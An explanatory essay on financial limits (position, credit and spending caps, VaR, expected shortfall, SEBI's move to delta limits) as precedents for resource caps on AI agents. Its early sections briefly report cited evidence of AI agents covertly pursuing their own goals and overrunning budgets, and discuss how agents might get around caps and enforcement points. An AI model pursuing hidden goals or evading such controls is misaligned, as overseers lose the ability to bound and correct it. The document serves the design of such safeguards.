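# Trading limits, credit limits and spending authority as precedents for AI resource caps

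## How organizations limit the people and programs that act for them

Trading limits, credit limits and spending authority are numerical caps that an organization sets on the people and programs acting for it. A bank caps how much of a currency a dealer may hold, and a lender caps how much a customer may borrow. A government department lets an official sign contracts up to a certain sum and reserves larger ones for a superior. AI safety researchers have proposed similar caps for AI systems, such as limits on spending or computing power. Banks and governments have long used such limits, and some failures were expensive enough that regulators investigated them in detail.

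### The problem of delegation

Economists call the party whose resources are at stake the principal, and the party who uses those resources on the principal's behalf the agent. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling spoke of an agency relationship wherever a principal hires someone by contract to do a job and leaves some of the decisions to them. If both parties pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can respond with incentives, such as a bonus, or spend money on monitoring. The agent can also pay for a guarantee of good conduct, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. Because these measures cost money, some gap usually remains between what the agent does and what is best for the principal. The cost of that gap to the principal is called the "residual loss".

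A footnote in the same paper defines monitoring to include budget restrictions and operating rules as well as observation. Limiting a trader or a buyer is therefore one of the costs of delegation, and the principal has to weigh it against the loss it prevents. A firm that banned trading would avoid all trading losses, but it would also give up any trading profits. Jensen and Meckling thought the problem was quite general, occurring in universities and government bureaus as much as in companies.

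In economics, the difficulty of controlling an agent comes from differences in information as well as differences in goals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that, in the idealised model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that secures good behaviour even from an agent with different goals. An agent who shares the principal's incentives exactly may still do something unwelcome, because the two have different information.

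*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's framework to AI agents. It assumes that the agents have no interests of their own, but still finds two reasons why they may not do what the principal wants. First, the principal cannot specify the objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Second, the agent acts on material that the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) rejects the assumption about interests. It cites evidence of AI agents covertly pursuing their own goals and argues that training can produce such conflicts. This dispute matters less for designing a limit than for predicting whether an agent will try to get around it, since a cap on holdings binds a greedy dealer and a confused one alike.

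### A trading desk and a purchasing office

A hypothetical coffee roaster has a trading desk that buys and sells coffee futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for coffee delivered in a later month. Its purchasing office buys roasting machines and vans.

The trader sends orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a stated quantity. When a counterparty accepts an order, the trade changes the trader's position, which is the quantity she holds. She buys 300 tonnes for December and is then long 300 tonnes, so she gains if the December price rises. She also sells 200 tonnes for March that she does not own. This makes her short 200 tonnes, so she gains if the March price falls. Her gross position is the sum of the two, 500 tonnes. Her net position is the difference, 100 tonnes long.

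A firm's exposure is how much it could lose or owe because of its positions, loans and outstanding orders. Suppose a trader has bought 300 tonnes of a commodity for December delivery and sold 200 tonnes for March. If both prices fall by $200 a tonne, she loses $60,000 on December and makes $40,000 on March. Her $20,000 loss is what the net position of 100 tonnes would suggest. But if December falls by $200 while March rises by $200, she loses $100,000, as she would on 500 tonnes. A firm that limits her exposure therefore needs to state whether it is counting net tonnes or total tonnes.

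A check on a trader's position limit should count her outstanding orders, because orders that each fit within the limit can together exceed it. For example, a trader whose firm allows her a net position of 150 tonnes might hold 100 and send two orders to buy 40 tonnes each. Either order alone would take her to 140, but both together would take her to 180. A control that compares each order only with her current position would let both through.

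The purchasing office also has exposure. When a clerk signs a contract for a $60,000 roaster, the firm owes the money even though it hasn't paid yet. If a firm lets the clerk sign alone for up to $10,000, its purchasing system might hold contracts between $10,000 and $100,000 until a manager approves them, and refuse any above $100,000. The $10,000 threshold is a soft limit, which raises an alert or requires approval, and the $100,000 threshold is a hard limit, which blocks the action.

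Soft limits can take effect before or after the firm is committed. A limit that holds a contract for approval is preventive, because the firm owes nothing until the manager agrees. A limit that emails the risk manager after a trade only detects a breach, because the position already exists and someone has to read the email and act on it. The damage can then reach roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time before someone acts. That may be tolerable for a clerk who signs three contracts a week, but it wasn't for Knight Capital, a brokerage that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its software sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013).

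Regulators tend to ask for both preventive controls and controls that detect problems afterward, and to put prevention first. The US rule on brokers' access to stock exchanges, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject any order that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, and immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff. The broker, not the customer sending the orders, must have direct and exclusive control of the financial checks. Outside finance, the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) also tells managers at federal agencies to give priority to preventive controls.

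### Five controls and what each one bounds

A position limit is a maximum on the quantity of an asset or contract that one party may hold. The coffee firm's 150 tonnes is a private limit that protects the firm. The CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, describes public limits as protection for the market against sudden price movements that excessive speculation can cause. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* gives a limit of 6,000 contracts for gold futures on the COMEX exchange in the month when delivery falls due.

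A credit limit caps how much one party can owe another. If the coffee firm lets a chain of cafés run up no more than $20,000 in unpaid bills, the firm can lose at most about $20,000 on those bills if the chain fails.

Pre-trade checks are automated tests that an order must pass before it reaches the market. They can apply a position or credit limit, but they also catch erroneous orders. The federal rule on market access names orders outside sensible price or size parameters and orders that look like duplicates. Such checks limit a single order or a short burst of orders. They need an enforcement point, where the firm can refuse an order, and every order must pass through it because one that reaches the exchange by another route is never checked.

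A kill switch cancels a trader's or a program's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. It limits how long a malfunction can last, provided someone or something triggers it, but it does not change existing holdings. If the coffee firm cuts off its trader, it still owns her 300 tonnes of December coffee and owes 200 tonnes for March.

A purchasing office can set out its rules in an authority matrix, a table showing who may approve each kind of commitment and up to what amount. Trading firms also use these tables. The Code of Federal Regulations requires certain derivatives dealers to authorize specified employees for particular types of transaction and to state any quantitative limits on that authority.

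### Resource caps as a safety specification

A proposal from research on guaranteed-safe AI makes these controls relevant to AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may fail to find the inputs on which it misbehaves. The paper calls for a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In this kind of architecture, the verifier must approve the AI system's output before it can affect the world, which resembles a pre-trade check but with a much more ambitious test.

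The specification is hard to write. Suppose the requirement is that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. One could instead specify something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Their scale of specifications runs from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything humans might want, in every context). Level 3 consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally.

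A resource cap, which is a maximum on what an AI system may use or control, such as money, computing power, network access or running copies, seems to belong at that level. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) expresses limits on use in a simple form. Each resource i has a budget bᵢ, and the amount consumed by time t is cᵢ(t). The system complies as long as cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource. The paper's sample budget allows 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external cost. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent's budget as limits on tokens, delay, money and energy. This kind of consumption never falls. A cap on what a system controls, such as the number of copies running at once, is more like a position limit, because the count can fall again.

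A spending cap is attractive because nobody needs to define harm in order to count dollars. Counting them doesn't require much of a world model either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but concedes that they remain hard to construct. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, but spending through a metered account is such a relation. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that there is no pressure to go on optimising. A system that has spent $3 of a $5 limit has fully complied, and spending less would not make it more compliant. One of their worked examples, the management of a computing centre, includes legal "compute caps" in its specification.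 They also count hardware with a time limit or a remote kill switch among the easier early projects.

Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two AI agents in a research system got stuck in a loop of clarifying things with each other. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, and the system had no budget limit. Telling an agent its budget is not enough. In experiments that Ye and Tan cite, language models often overran a tight token budget given to them as an instruction. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes a limit that the surrounding system imposes from a budget that the agent must reason about as it plans. Reasoning about a budget may improve the agent's planning, but only an imposed limit can block anything. In ordinary computing, such a limit usually acts late, when the operating system kills a program that has already exceeded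 its allowance.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026. Because Khan searched for overruns, the cases show that they recur across independently written software, but not how common they are. Khan found that the usual safeguards do not stop spending before the agent commits to a call. They either detect the spending after the agent has paid or reject the request in the network after the agent has sent it. Khan's alternative reserves an estimated cost before each call and refuses the call if the reservation would break the cap. The cap held in all 160 live trials, which used varied settings, but the default estimate was over-cautious, reserving four to six times the actual cost. The method also gives no firm guarantee for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning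 that the limit on output does not cover.

One of Khan's experiments reproduces the problem of the two coffee orders. Several sub-agents drew on one budget through a counter without proper locking, and they exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. This never happened with a correctly locked counter, which makes each sub-agent wait until the previous reservation is recorded.

A cap on running time also makes other safety questions answerable. No general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing, but if a program may run for at most an hour, one can run it in isolation for an hour and see. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a result of this sort for AI agents that use tools. It shows that once time, memory and context are bounded, every run either halts or repeats itself, so simulation can determine whether it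 is safe. However, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that no checker can always give the right answer in less time than the cap allows the program. Its proof constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. Enforcing the cap avoids this problem, because a meter can halt a program at its limit without predicting what the program would have done next.

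There is a fair case that engineers can state a resource cap precisely and, with care, enforce it, but the cap does not necessarily limit harm. An agent with $5 to spend may still have the password to a customer database, and it could delete the database while spending almost nothing. Using a dollar limit to limit damage requires an estimate of how much damage a dollar can do, which is part of the world model that the cap seemed to make unnecessary. The coffee firm has the same problem on a small scale when it limits net tonnes and then loses money on gross tonnes. The question in both cases is under what conditions a numerical cap has limited the damage an agent can do, and whether AI systems meet those conditions.

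## What a limit measures: notional value, sensitivity, value-at-risk and stress loss

A firm that caps a trader's holdings has to choose what the cap measures. Suppose a bank lets a dealer hold up to $100 million of US government debt. The limit allows her to buy either bills that repay the money in three months or bonds that repay it in ten years, although the bonds would lose much more value if market interest rates rose. Both would fall in price because buyers could earn more on newly issued debt, but the owner of the bills would earn the old rate for only three months, while the owner of the bonds would earn it for ten years.

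Banks commonly measure such positions in four ways. The notional value is the face amount. A sensitivity is the change in value for a small change in one market price or rate. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss a position has a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding over a set period. A stress loss is the loss in a specified extreme scenario. The table below applies all four to the bill and the bond, and adds expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. It assumes that daily changes in yields, the annual returns buyers of the debt demand, have a standard deviation of 6 basis points (0.06 percentage points).

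| Measure | Three-month bill | Ten-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Notional value | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss per basis point | $2,500 | $80,000 |
| One-day VaR, 99% | $35,000 | $1.1 million |
| One-day expected shortfall, worst 1% | $40,000 | $1.3 million |
| Stress loss, yields up 200 basis points | $0.5 million | $16 million |

On every measure except notional value, the bond is about 32 times as risky as the bill.

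### Notional value and sensitivity

The notional value of a shareholding is N = Q × P, quantity times price. For a loan, a bond or a contract whose payments depend on a principal sum, it is the principal. Anyone with an accurate list of holdings can compute it, and an auditor can check it without a model. If the bank counts face amounts, the dealer can exceed her limit only by buying more. When it counts market values, a price rise can also take her over the limit, as when a $95 million shareholding rises by 10% and passes a $100 million cap.

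Notional value is a flawed measure because it does not distinguish a bill from a bond. It is an even worse measure for options, which give their owner the right to buy something (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price, the strike. A call on $100 million of shares has a notional value of $100 million even if the strike is so far above the current price that the option is nearly worthless.

Sensitivities deal with this. For debt, the usual one is the value of a basis point:

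BPV = V(y) − V(y + 0.0001) ≈ D × V × 0.0001

V(y) is the value of the debt at yield y, and D is its modified duration, roughly the percentage fall in price when the yield rises by one percentage point. For the bill, D is about 0.25, so a rise of one basis point costs the holder $100 million × 0.25 × 0.0001 = $2,500. For the bond, D is about 8, so the same rise costs $80,000. A dealer with a limit of $80,000 per basis point could therefore hold $100 million of the bonds or $3.2 billion of the bills.

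The corresponding figure for an option is its delta, Δ = ∂V/∂S, where V is the option's value and S is the price of the underlying asset. A call with a delta of 0.5 gains about 50 cents when the share rises by a dollar, so for small moves 1,000 such calls behave like 500 shares. A put has a negative delta because it gains when the price falls. A firm can add options and shares together by first multiplying each option position by its delta.

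The value of a basis point is easy to check because it depends only on the bond's payment dates and current yield. Delta depends on a pricing model and an estimate of the asset's future volatility, so two competent firms can calculate different deltas.

Both figures can also exceed a limit without the trader doing anything. If yields fall by one percentage point, the bond's loss per basis point grows from about $80,000 to about $90,000. A trader with a limit of $85,000 would then be in breach, even though the fall in yields made her a large profit.

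A sensitivity does not show how far rates are likely to move, and a net sensitivity can mislead in the same way as the coffee trader's net tonnage. Suppose the dealer buys $100 million of the bonds and sells short $3.2 billion of the bills. Her net sensitivity is zero, because each side gains or loses $80,000 per basis point. But if bond yields rise by 10 basis points while bill yields do not change, she loses $800,000.

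### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

VaR adds an estimate of how far prices move. If L is the loss over the next day and α is the chosen probability, then

VaR_α = the smallest number ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

VaR is a quantile of the loss distribution. The simplest way for banks to estimate that distribution is to assume that yield changes are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In a normal distribution, 99% of outcomes lie below a point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the 99% VaR is 2.33 × σ × BPV. With σ at 6 basis points, that is about $35,000 for the bill and $1.1 million for the bond.

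The historical method uses past changes directly instead of assuming a normal distribution. An analyst might take the yield changes on the last 500 trading days, apply each one to today's position and rank the 500 losses. The 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss, because five losses in 500, or 1%, are worse. If the six largest rises in yield were 25, 21, 18, 17, 16 and 15 basis points, the bond's VaR would be 15 × $80,000 = $1.2 million.

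That figure would be the same if the worst day had brought a rise of 250 basis points instead of 25, because VaR measures where the worst 1% of losses begins, not how large they are. Expected shortfall is the average of those losses. In the historical example, the five worst rises average 19.4 basis points, so the expected shortfall is $1.55 million. Under the normal distribution it is 2.67 × σ × BPV, or about $1.3 million. The two measures are close for normal losses, so the choice between them matters most when the worst losses are much larger than a normal distribution predicts.

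Both measures depend on the near future resembling the data. They can also rise without a trade. If the standard deviation of yields rises from 6 to 9 basis points, the bond's VaR rises from $1.1 million to $1.7 million. A firm can lower VaR by changing the model, as JPMorgan did in 2012 shortly before large trading losses. Lenders use a similar quantile, potential future exposure, to estimate how much a borrower or trading partner may come to owe them.

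The standard check on a VaR model is backtesting, which compares its figures with actual results. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR two or three times. The test is fair but slow, because a model whose figure covered only 98% of days would still have about a one-in-four chance of showing three breaches or fewer in a year. Expected shortfall is harder to test, because it requires judging the average size of a handful of losses instead of counting them.

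### Stress loss

A stress test leaves probability out. The firm specifies a scenario, reprices the portfolio and takes the difference:

Stress loss = V(current prices) − V(scenario prices)

If yields rise by 200 basis points, multiplying by the basis-point values gives a loss of $0.5 million on the bill and $16 million on the bond. Full repricing gives a slightly smaller loss on the bond, because its sensitivity shrinks as yields rise. A ten-year bond with a 4% annual coupon is worth its face amount at a 4% yield and about 85.3% of it at a 6% yield, a loss of $14.7 million on $100 million. For someone who has sold options, this multiplication can understate the loss, because the sensitivity of a sold option can grow as the market moves against the seller.

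Under the normal model above, a one-day rise of 200 basis points is a 33-standard-deviation move, so it would effectively never happen. But rates can rise that far over several months, and a bank that cannot sell in the meantime will take the whole loss. The firm can justify the scenario by pointing to a past crisis or by deciding that it wants to survive such an event.

Anyone with the portfolio and the pricing formulas can reproduce a stress loss, but nobody can check whether the list of scenarios includes the one that will matter. The dealer who is long bonds and short bills shows a stress loss near zero if every scenario moves all yields by the same amount. Like a sensitivity, a stress loss can change when prices do, even without a trade.

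### When value-at-risk penalizes diversification

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". If ρ(X) is the measured risk of position X, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if X loses at least as much as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding k dollars of cash to a position lowers its risk by k, so ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) − k.
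- Positive homogeneity: multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number, so ρ(aX) = aρ(X).
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose a company bond has a 0.8% chance of defaulting within the year, in which case its owner loses everything. If an investor puts $100 million into it, the chance of any loss is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is zero (ignoring interest). A second investor puts $50 million into this bond and $50 million into another company's bond, which has the same chance of default and defaults independently. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%. That is above 1%, so the second investor's VaR is $50 million, even though this portfolio is more diversified.

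Expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, sensibly ranks the single bond as riskier than the split portfolio. The single bond has a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million, so it loses that amount in 80% of its worst cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $80 million. The split portfolio's worst cases are almost all single defaults, and the average loss is $50.3 million.

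If a bank gives each of two desks a limit of $5 million on a subadditive measure, their combined risk on that measure cannot exceed $10 million. VaR gives no such guarantee. Each of the two $50 million bonds has a VaR of zero on its own, so two desks could hold one each, both report no risk, and leave the bank with a VaR of $50 million. David Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, objected that VaR does not allow a firm to allocate risk limits among its activities.

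VaR is subadditive when losses are jointly normal, so a desk trading government bonds may never run into this failure. It appears when losses are rare and large, as with defaults or options sold far from the current price. Expected shortfall and the largest loss over a fixed list of scenarios have all four properties in every case. Artzner and colleagues showed that scenario-based methods, suitably generalised, can produce any coherent measure.

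Coherent risk measures can also understate the risk of large holdings. Positive homogeneity, one of the conditions for coherence, implies that a holding ten times as large is exactly ten times as risky. But someone who has to sell the larger holding quickly may drive the price down and lose more than ten times as much.

### Why the Basel rules moved to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of bank regulators from the main financial centres, sets standards for the capital that banks hold to absorb losses. Capital requirements rise with measured risk, so they give banks the same reasons to care about the measure as trading limits do, although they are not limits on traders. From 1996, the Committee let banks use their own VaR models to compute the requirement for trading losses.

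Losses in the financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that capital requirements based on VaR were too low. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) describes the flaws in VaR. VaR ignored losses with a probability below 1%, which gave banks an incentive to hold positions that rarely lost much but could occasionally lose very large amounts. The models assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, but in the crisis many banks held similar positions and could not exit them. The models also counted diversification benefits based on pre-crisis correlations, but those benefits disappeared when the crisis came.

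The Committee first amended the rules in 2009 by adding a second VaR figure, estimated from a period of market stress. *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, and the second consultation under that title (2013) settled on 97.5% expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses. The Committee expected this to capture broadly as much risk as 99% VaR. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. For the single company bond above, 99% VaR is zero and 97.5% expected shortfall is $32 million.

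Changing the formula would have done little about the other two problems, and the current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, deals with them separately. A bank has to find the twelve months since at least 2007 in which its present portfolio would have lost most. Because many of today's prices have no record going that far back, it does this with a reduced set of prices and rates and then scales up:

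ES = ES(reduced set, stress period) × ES(full set, now) ÷ ES(reduced set, now)

If the reduced set gives $40 million in the stress period and $20 million now, and the full set gives $24 million now, the bank multiplies $40 million by 24/20 to get $48 million. It may not use a ratio below 1. It must also assume that it needs between 10 and 120 days to get out of a position, depending on the market. To account for diversification, the bank averages two figures. The first uses its own correlations, and the second adds up the figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit, with no allowance for diversification between them. If two classes have expected shortfalls of $30 million and $40 million, and the bank's model puts the combination at $50 million, the requirement is the average of $50 million and $70 million, or $60 million.

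The standard requires cruder and harsher measures as the data get worse. Where a bank has too few price observations to model a risk, it must use a stress scenario in place of expected shortfall. If it cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss.

VaR has remained in use. Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* to expected shortfall reported that regulators proposed to drop VaR for capital but wanted to keep it for backtesting. Backtesting VaR means counting breaches, which is simpler than testing an average of rare losses. The new standards have also been slow to take effect, and swissQuant's *Yet Another Review of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)* describes them as not yet live in many jurisdictions.

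### India's change from notional value to delta

The Securities and Exchange Board of India, or SEBI, went through a similar change for position limits on index options, which are options on the level of a share index such as the Nifty. Since March 2020 it had allowed a trader ₹5 billion of net notional value in index options, beyond whatever the trader's own shares or cash covered. (Indian documents give this as ₹500 crore, a crore being ten million.)

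In February 2025, SEBI's *Consultation Paper on Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring* explained how netting defeated this limit. Suppose a trader buys calls with a notional value of ₹100 billion and a delta of 0.5, and sells calls with the same notional value, a higher strike and a delta of 0.1. The net notional value is zero, so the trader has used none of the limit. But the net delta is ₹40 billion, so for small price moves the trader gains or loses as much as someone who owns ₹40 billion of shares. SEBI looked at the 50 largest positions on each side of two index products on every trading day of November 2024. In 89% of cases the net delta was within ₹5 billion, but in 1% it was above ₹100 billion while the net notional value was far lower.

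SEBI also wanted to make it harder for traders to trigger trading bans by piling up nearly worthless options on a single stock, which the notional measure allowed. Exchanges ban trades that add to positions in a stock once the total reaches 95% of a market-wide ceiling. When SEBI tested its proposed rules on data from July to September 2024, the number of bans fell from 366 to 27. The proposal also changed the ceiling, so the switch to delta does not account for the whole drop.

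SEBI proposed two limits for index options, one on net delta and one on gross delta. It added the gross limit because net delta can be low when risk is high. A trader who sells a call and a put at the current index level has a net delta near zero, but loses money if the index moves far in either direction. SEBI could have set separate limits for how fast delta changes and for sensitivity to volatility, but preferred a gross limit as a simpler substitute.

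FIA's letter to SEBI (2025), from a trade association whose members include derivatives trading firms, objected to nearly all of this. One objection was that delta changes even when a trader does not trade. FIA gave the example of a combination of options with a fixed maximum loss, whose use of the limit rose by about 50% after the index rose by 2%. Traders near their limits would have to cut positions during large market moves. Market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) might have to sell at once in a falling market instead of spreading the sales out. FIA also argued that the gross limit did not serve its purpose. Someone who buys both a call and a put can lose only the price paid, yet uses as much of the gross limit as someone who sells both. Meanwhile, cheap options close to expiry have a small delta that can grow very fast.

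The formula that the National Stock Exchange uses bears FIA out on the last point. According to NSE's *Standard Operating Procedure for Future Equivalent (FutEq)/(Delta) Intraday Position Limits Monitoring* (2025), the delta of a call is N(d₁) and that of a put is N(d₁) − 1, where N is the cumulative normal distribution and

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] ÷ (σ√T)

Here S is the index level, K the strike, r the interest rate, σ the annual volatility and T the time to expiry in years. A call two days from expiry with a strike of 25,500 has a delta of 0.014 when the index stands at 25,000, volatility is 12% and the interest rate is 5.5%. If the index then rises by 2%, to 25,500, the delta becomes 0.515. If a trader held ₹100 billion of these calls by notional value, their delta position would grow from ₹1.4 billion to about ₹53 billion without their placing an order.

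FIA's other main complaint was that the proposed limits were too low. On one day in February 2025, the gross delta of a few Nifty options near the index level was more than 40 times the proposed end-of-day gross limit of ₹15 billion. That figure covers the whole market, while the limit would apply to each trader, so it shows only that many firms would have had to share the business. FIA doubted that so many existed, and asked SEBI to keep the existing gross notional limit and set the net delta limit at ₹75 billion.

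SEBI kept delta as its measure and raised the limits. Its *Measures for Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring in Equity Derivatives* (2025), issued in May, set the end-of-day limits, which took effect in July with a transition period until December, but set no fixed limits for positions during the day. An end-of-day limit offers little protection on days when options expire, because the expiring options no longer exist by the evening. By September SEBI had seen very large positions on such days, and its *Framework for Intraday Position Limits Monitoring for Equity Index Derivatives* (2025) added intraday limits.

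| Delta limit per trader, per index | Proposed, February 2025 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| End of day, net | ₹5 billion | ₹15 billion |
| End of day, gross | ₹15 billion | ₹100 billion each for long and short |
| During the day, net | ₹10 billion | ₹50 billion |
| During the day, gross | ₹25 billion | ₹100 billion each for long and short |

Exchanges check the intraday limits by taking at least four snapshots at random times, so they detect breaches but do not block them. NSE's published procedure responds to the problems FIA raised in two ways. First, a trader whose position is over the limit in a snapshot has 15 minutes to reduce it, except near the close. This gives traders time to correct breaches caused by market moves. Second, the formula uses the previous day's volatility so that traders can calculate the same delta as the exchange, but the figure is then out of date on days when volatility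 jumps, which is when delta limits matter most.

In NSE's worked example, a trader owns 1,750,000 calls with a delta of 0.7 and 500,000 puts with a delta of −0.5, and has sold 25,000 calls with a delta of 0.8 and 1,550,000 puts with a delta of −0.8. A sold put has a positive delta, so the net figure is 1,225,000 − 250,000 − 20,000 + 1,240,000 = 2,195,000 units of the index. At an index level of 25,000, the net position is worth about ₹54.9 billion, which breaches the net limit of ₹50 billion. The gross long delta is ₹61.6 billion and the gross short delta is ₹6.8 billion, both well inside the gross limit.

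The change is still incomplete. Limits on index futures still use gross notional value, which does little harm because a future has a delta of 1. Limits on the combined positions of a broker and its clients were still notional in December 2025, when SEBI's *Review of existing position limits for Trading Members in Equity Derivatives Segment* proposed measuring options by delta in these limits as well. In July 2026, NSE's *Changes in Future Equivalent (FutEq)/(Delta) Intraday Position Limits Monitoring* added a fifth snapshot to fit a new closing auction. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Derivatives trading may need more guardrails, says Sebi's KVR Murty* reported that SEBI was considering whether derivatives needed further safeguards, with expiry days again the main concern.

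### Why firms set several limits at once

Measures that use a model are more precise than simple ones but less robust, because they depend on the model being accurate. A firm can use both kinds so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses, as in the example of the bill and the bond.

Suppose the bank gives its dealer four limits: $2 billion of gross notional value, a sensitivity of $100,000 per basis point, $1.5 million of VaR and a stress loss of $20 million. If she buys bills, she reaches the notional limit first, at $2 billion, and the other three would each allow about twice as much. If she buys ten-year bonds, she reaches the sensitivity and stress limits first, at $125 million, and the VaR limit would allow $134 million.

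If the standard deviation of yields doubles to 12 basis points, the VaR limit allows only $67 million of bonds and becomes the binding limit. If the standard deviation halves to 3 basis points, the VaR limit allows $269 million, but the sensitivity and stress limits cap her position at $125 million. The second case matters more because a VaR limit on its own lets positions grow during quiet periods, so traders may be holding the most when volatility rises again.

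The notional limit also catches the position that was long bonds and short bills. Its net sensitivity is zero, its stress loss is near zero if all yields move together in the scenario, and its VaR is small if they have moved together in the past, but its gross notional value is $3.3 billion. The Basel Committee proposed a similar check in 2013. It would have divided a desk's modelled capital requirement by a measure of the desk's size that used no model. A desk with a very low ratio would have lost permission to use its model or faced extra capital charges. The Committee warned that the size measure would defeat its purpose if it came to rely on models too.

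A dealer with four limits is more likely than a dealer with one to breach a limit through a market move alone. If her firm insists on immediate compliance, she may have to sell at a bad time. A single notional limit would avoid that, but it would have to be low enough for the riskiest thing she may buy. To hold her bonds to $125 million, the bank would have to hold her bills to $125 million as well, even though $4 billion of bills loses the same amount per basis point as $125 million of bonds.

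## How a profit-seeking trader responds to a risk limit

A trader who earns a bonus on profits has reason to look for trades that use up little of her limit. Suppose she sells insurance against a market event with a probability of 0.5%. She collects $1 now and pays out $201 if the event happens, for a net loss of $200. On average the trade loses half a cent (0.995 × $1 − 0.005 × $200 = −$0.005). If she makes it once a month, she still has a 74% chance of going five years without a loss.

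The trade has a 0.5% chance of losing $200. Because that chance is below 1%, the trade's 99% VaR shows no loss. The same is true of a million copies, so a VaR limit permits the trade at any size, even one with a 0.5% chance of costing the bank $200 million. An expected-shortfall limit does restrict the size, because it applies to the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. In those cases, the trade loses $200 half the time and gains $1 the other half, an average loss of $99.50. With a limit of $10 million, the trader could hold about 100,000 copies and lose at most about $20 million.

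### Insuring against moderate losses but not extreme ones

The trader in this example gambles with the bank's money, but a VaR limit can also distort the choices of a cautious investor. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), modelled an investor who trades shares and a riskless bond continuously, without costs, until a fixed date. She maximises the expected utility of her final wealth W, and she is risk-averse, so each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Her limit is

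P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

where F is a floor on wealth and α is a small probability such as 1%. The limit applies only to her wealth on the final date.

Her best plan depends on what insurance costs. Each final state of the market has a state price ξ, which is the cost today of receiving a dollar in that state, divided by the state's probability. It is highest in the states where the market has fallen most. Basak and Shapiro found that she should aim for

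- W = I(yξ) in good states, where ξ is below ξ₁
- W = F in intermediate states, where ξ is between ξ₁ and ξ₂
- W = I(yξ) in the worst states, where ξ is ξ₂ or more

Here I is the inverse of her marginal utility, so W falls as yξ rises. The constant y is set so that the whole plan costs exactly her starting wealth, and ξ₂ is the level that ξ exceeds with probability α. The limit allows her to end below the floor in 1% of cases, and she leaves the worst states uninsured because they cost the most to insure. Insuring the intermediate states costs money, which raises y and leaves her with less than an unconstrained investor in both the good states and the worst ones.

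Several of Basak and Shapiro's charts use a one-year horizon, an α of 1% and a floor at 90% of initial wealth. Under these settings, the formula gives an investor who starts with $100 million and has no limit a 28% chance of ending below $90 million. The limit cuts that chance to 1%. But at the edge of the worst 1% of states, the unconstrained investor has about $45 million left and the limited one about $40 million. In a slightly better state, the limited investor has $90 million.

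The investor with a limit may also take more risk after the market has fallen. When she could still end up in the worst 1% of outcomes or avoid it, she holds more shares than she would without a limit, because a recovery would bring her back to the floor and the limit does not penalise a deeper loss.

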